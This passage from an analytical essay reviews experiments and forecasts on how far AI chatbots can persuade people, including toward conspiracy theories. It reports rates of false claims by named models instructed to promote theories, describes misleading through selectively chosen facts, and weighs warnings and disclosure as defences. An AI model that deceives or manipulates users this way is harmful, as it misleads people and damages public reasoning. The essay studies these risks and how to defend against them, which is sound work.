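Costello and colleagues tested part of this question in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. Each then had a typed conversation, usually five to ten minutes long, with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so an AI that argued for one was nearly always promoting a falsehood.

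| AI | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

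With the first two versions of GPT-4o, falsehood and truth were about equally persuasive on average. Participants didn't seem to notice when an AI was misleading them. They rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the truthful AI's, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more. But truth more often produced very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

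The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really try, and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did try, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. The most persuasive chatbots in the political experiments were also often less accurate, but neither result shows that lies are what persuades people. Claude's rate of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief by more. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by about 11 points. An AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Kokotajlo had this danger in mind when he ranked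 selective reporting above fake news.

Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a strong preference for the truth into a capable model. But the other three companies' models mostly did as they were told, and a movement that wants to spread a falsehood can use one of those instead.

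After each conversation that promoted a theory, a second AI rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but few people who fall for propaganda get such help. The correction came immediately, from an AI that had the whole transcript, and after the researchers had told participants that they had probably heard false claims.

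The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Truth had a clear advantage here. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, willingness to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and that increase could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the advantage might shrink or reverse in a movement where doubting the theory damages a person's reputation. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to put conspiracy theories online.

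### From one conversation to a whole society

If an AI is equally persuasive in both directions, what happens to a population's beliefs depends on who uses it more. Suppose everyone has one conversation about a false theory, 60% of them with an AI that promotes it, and each conversation moves belief by 12 points. The average belief then rises by

0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 12 = 2.4 points.

With the effects that GPT-4o had under the accuracy instruction, the AI would have to argue for the falsehood in about 70% of conversations to offset those in which it argued against it. Which of these scenarios occurs depends on what developers allow and who pays for the conversations, and we can't learn either from an experiment that randomly assigns people to an AI. The weak effects of chatbots outside the laboratory suggest that the real changes would be smaller.

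Persuasion can also do a good deal of harm without changing the average belief. If half the conversations push people one way and half push them the other, the average stays the same, but the two halves of the population end up 24 points apart. A society can also hold roughly accurate beliefs on average while losing what it needs to solve a new problem, such as sources that several sides trust or officials who will change their minds. Surveys of individual beliefs don't measure these directly.

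Costello and colleagues also deliberately studied undecided people, so they could not test the future that Kokotajlo thought realistic, in which believers choose an AI that agrees with them and return to it for years. The earlier experiments show that an AI can change believers' minds, but the researchers chose which side the AI took.

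## Should AI strategists track the problem or build defences?

Kokotajlo's fifth premise is that a society that reasons worse will handle AI risk worse. This is true almost by definition if the society reasons worse about everything. The premise could fail if the decline mostly affected already contentious subjects, such as religion and party politics, and spared a newer, more technical subject like AI. It could also fail if a few executives and officials make the important decisions and their judgement doesn't follow the public's. Kokotajlo worried about a decline among such people too, but that would be even harder to measure than a decline among the public.

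Kokotajlo gave 5% credence to persuasion tools being more important even than AI alignment and being "Cause X", effective altruists' name for a hugely important cause they have overlooked. He thought that chance was worth investigating. He had doubts about prevention, partly because many people were already raising the alarm about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms. The problem might not be very neglected, and his community might have little influence over it. He still wanted a forecast of the decline in collective reasoning to guide AI policy, but gave no example of how it would. Presumably it would make a plan to get rules in place early look better than one that relies on broad public agreement ten years from now.

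Even a 5% chance can justify some investigation. Suppose one person could find out for certain in a year whether persuasion tools are Cause X. The year is well spent if a positive answer would improve other people's work by the equivalent of more than

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years

of one person's time. That is a low bar for a field with hundreds of people in it. But if the investigator has only a one-in-ten chance of recognising Cause X when it is there, the bar rises to 200 years. So a lot depends on whether anyone can measure the effect.

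Kokotajlo thought people should be more eager than he was to investigate the problem if they cared less about alignment, expected AGI later, or thought a fast takeoff less likely. People who care less about alignment give up less by moving away from it, and later AGI or a slower takeoff gives a gradual harm more years to build up. By these criteria, Kokotajlo himself had reason to work on something else. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) gives 2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

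### How his own forecasts turned out

In 2021, Kokotajlo told the LessWrong reviewer that the predictions drawn from his essay were too early. He suggested a story he had written that August, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a better guide to what he expected.

By 2024 in the story, companies and campaigns are training large models to spread propaganda. Some models learn from random polling which content pushes people towards a chosen opinion. A newsfeed algorithm learns to steer users away from saying anything "worthy of censorship in the next 48 hours". By 2026, the internet has split into territories controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email client, social network and payment processor. Many Western governments are gridlocked because their politicians are products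 of this environment.

The predicted split is the one that most clearly failed to happen. Kokotajlo later commented that the part about the Mormons "totally didn't happen". He saw Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's creation of Truth Social as steps towards a split, but many left-wing users stayed on Twitter. He also said he had been mostly wrong about censorship, which had not advanced as quickly as he forecast. The gridlock prediction can't be assessed, because American politics was already polarised and nobody knows how much AI added.

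Two of the forecasts did better. The story predicted that hundreds of millions of people would be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026, which was too low. It also predicted a patchwork of regulation that would cover some kinds of propaganda and miss others. This fairly describes the European rules that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) discuss in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. A separate EU regulation requires political ads to name their sponsors, but it does not govern chatbots. Under these two rules, a campaign's chatbot must disclose that it is an AI but not that it is trying to persuade users.

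Outside graders mostly praised the story but treated its propaganda predictions as an exception. Alexander, who helped with Kokotajlo's next scenario and so is not a neutral judge, wrote that a rise in AI-generated propaganda "failed to materialize". *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which covers the years up to 2024, reports a sense that the technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society.

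In an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*), Kokotajlo said of his propaganda forecast, "I think I basically missed this". He usually explains this by saying that governments, companies and campaigns have been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but he is no longer sure that this is true. He also suggested that he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to leave for their own platforms. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, and the companies did less of it.

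Training a model to change people's opinions is also technically difficult, because the company has to measure whether the opinions have changed. Hackenburg's team could do this because its participants filled in a survey after each conversation. Ordinary users don't, and influence that takes months to work gives a very slow training signal.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect. He thinks it could be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone realising, or so small that it hardly matters. The whole forecast could not have come true unnoticed, because people could hardly overlook four separate internets, even if they missed subtle nudging. His error bars also seem too wide for chatbots. He argued that a company trying to influence people subtly would leave little trace in any single answer, so researchers should look for effects on the users.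 Kalla's eight-week experiment did that and found an effect of about one point. Kokotajlo cites nothing comparable for feeds or bots. He said the people who run the bot farms have the best data and don't publish papers.

The plan to track the problem has had mixed results. Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected, so he and others could check it against what happened. But after more than five years, he can't say whether the effect he wanted people to forecast is large or negligible. More forecasting won't fix that without better measurements, and the most useful measurements would probably come from long randomised experiments on feeds.

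### What a defence would have to do

Kokotajlo wrote several times that defences would improve. Wei Dai asked him what defences he had in mind, and could himself think of only two that would work in the long run. One is to solve "meta-philosophy", roughly the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, so that people's AIs can filter out arguments that are persuasive but incorrect. The other is to retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and block all communication from outside.

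Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run but thought there were more immediate hurdles. For the short run he mentioned Wikipedia, the internet's searchable record of conversations, and debate, a proposal to have AIs argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. Beyond these, he hoped that technology could help in ways people had not yet thought of. This is a thin answer, given that premise 2 is about whether the tools improve faster than the defences.

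Filters against propaganda could make ideologies stickier, which is the harm they are meant to prevent. A reader of *What 2026 Looks Like* suggested generating propaganda for a thousand true claims and a thousand false ones, then training an AI to tell the two apart. Kokotajlo replied that propaganda usually isn't false in a way that all sides could verify, and works mainly through the choice and presentation of facts. He expected each faction to train a filter that blocked the other factions' propaganda.

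Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, raises a similar worry in *Risks from AI persuasion*. In one pessimistic scenario, technology companies under pressure to stop fake news have AI reply to misleading posts, and they refine the replies based on how well they work. This is very close to training an AI to persuade people of whatever experts and authorities believe. Barnes also thinks that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful could lock in today's biases.

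Barnes still favours building defences if they are fairly tractable. The essay estimates that the threat from persuasion, considered separately from alignment, is perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from standard alignment failures. On that estimate, a year of work on persuasion does as much good as a year on alignment only if it removes ten times as large a share of its problem. Kokotajlo's doubts about prevention suggest that it wouldn't. But Barnes thinks the two problems overlap, because getting an AI to explain things correctly rather than persuasively is an alignment problem, and most work on either should help with the other. This overlap makes the comparison less unfavourable to work on persuasion.

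Barnes's essay proposes not building AIs that are too good at persuasion and limiting how much time people spend with them. Society could also learn to distinguish AIs that manipulate from those that inform, then ban the manipulative ones or attach warnings to them. Individuals could use AI to filter what they read, check that they are talking to a human, or learn to think more critically. Barnes wanted developers to train models to be truthful rather than to hold particular values, and not to train them on simple customer feedback, which rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear. Companies may already find this last piece of advice hard to follow. Kokotajlo said in the *Asterisk* interview that an OpenAI employee believed the company's product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them upgrades, though this is a second-hand account of one person's opinion.

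### Warnings, labels and lessons

Some of these defences are easy enough to test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the information on the screen varied. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

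Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, so the label made no meaningful difference. This is not very surprising, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Showing people the chatbot's instructions, which told it to hide its purpose, halved the effect to 6.3 points but did not eliminate it. The EU now requires disclosing that a chatbot is an AI, but not disclosing its instructions.

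Participants who saw the instructions also supported stronger penalties against the campaign. This complicates premise 5 a little. People who notice that an AI is trying to manipulate them may become more willing to regulate it, which could make some AI risks easier to handle. But they may not notice, and wanting to punish a campaign is very different from taking the risk of catastrophe seriously.

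A general warning may be enough to make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling some participants in the second experiment which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

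The reduction by half was small in absolute terms, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale when pooled in points rather than percentages. Still, a notice that takes seconds to read achieved roughly the same proportional reduction as revealing the chatbot's full instructions did in the British experiment. Telling people that the AI may have a motive seems to be what helps.

Longer lessons may help too, but the evidence is weaker. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which people play a language model going through its training. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to play it or to watch a video on the history of AI. An AI then asked them to donate to charity, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. If half of the video group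 had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so the true effect could be close to zero.

A defence that makes people more sceptical but no more discerning weakens good arguments as well as bad ones. In the earlier example, average belief in a false theory rose by 2.4 points because AIs promoted it in 60% of conversations. A warning that halved the effect of every conversation would cut the rise to 1.2 points. But if AIs argued against the theory in 60% of conversations, the same warning would halve the fall in belief. This is a mild form of the harm in Benquo's question, where people protect themselves from bad arguments by discounting good ones.

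Fan and colleagues found slight evidence that players were more discerning than the video group. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the video group did ($72 vs. $63) and less to the AI with no cause ($43 vs. $61). But these subgroups are small, and the game may have changed who agreed to pay. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to protect people from manipulation while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

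The experiments also guaranteed that everyone in the relevant group saw the warning. If warnings reached a quarter of persuasive conversations and halved the effect in each, total persuasion would fall by only about 12%. Warnings would probably miss the worst conversations, because a movement that runs its own chatbot has no reason to display one. A legal duty to disclose instructions would need audits, since a campaign could lie about them. People might also stop reading the notices after seeing many of them. Neither warnings nor disclosure helps much with believers who choose a chatbot because it agrees with them, since they already know its purpose and like it. For campaigns that approach strangers through mainstream products, though, a warning is so easy to add that even a 12% reduction would probably be worth having.

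### What the AI companies watch for

AI companies could track persuasion better than outsiders because they see the conversations. But in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to prepare for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework now covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI instead deals with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

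OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The decline that Kokotajlo described fails at least two of these tests because it is hard to measure and gradual by definition, although it might become irremediable if it lasted past the point of no return. OpenAI's decision is therefore consistent with its criteria, but criteria like these will exclude almost any slow harm, however large it eventually becomes.

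Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the big change he was "definitely not okay with". Persuasion was no longer even one of the framework's research categories, which cover risks that need more study before they qualify for tracking. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version and thought other companies should have copied it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

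Other companies' frameworks have changed since Mowshowitz described them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations and lists harmful manipulation as a key risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The wording suggests that OpenAI returned to the subject because of regulation, after its own criteria had excluded it.

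These frameworks are better suited to catching a dangerous new model than a slow decline. A company can test whether a model is unusually manipulative before releasing it, but an effect of one point over eight weeks, like the one Kalla found, probably wouldn't count as severe. To learn whether such effects add up, a company would have to follow its users' opinions for years and let outsiders see the results. Users might reasonably object, because a company would need the same record of how each conversation changed their opinions to train a more persuasive model.
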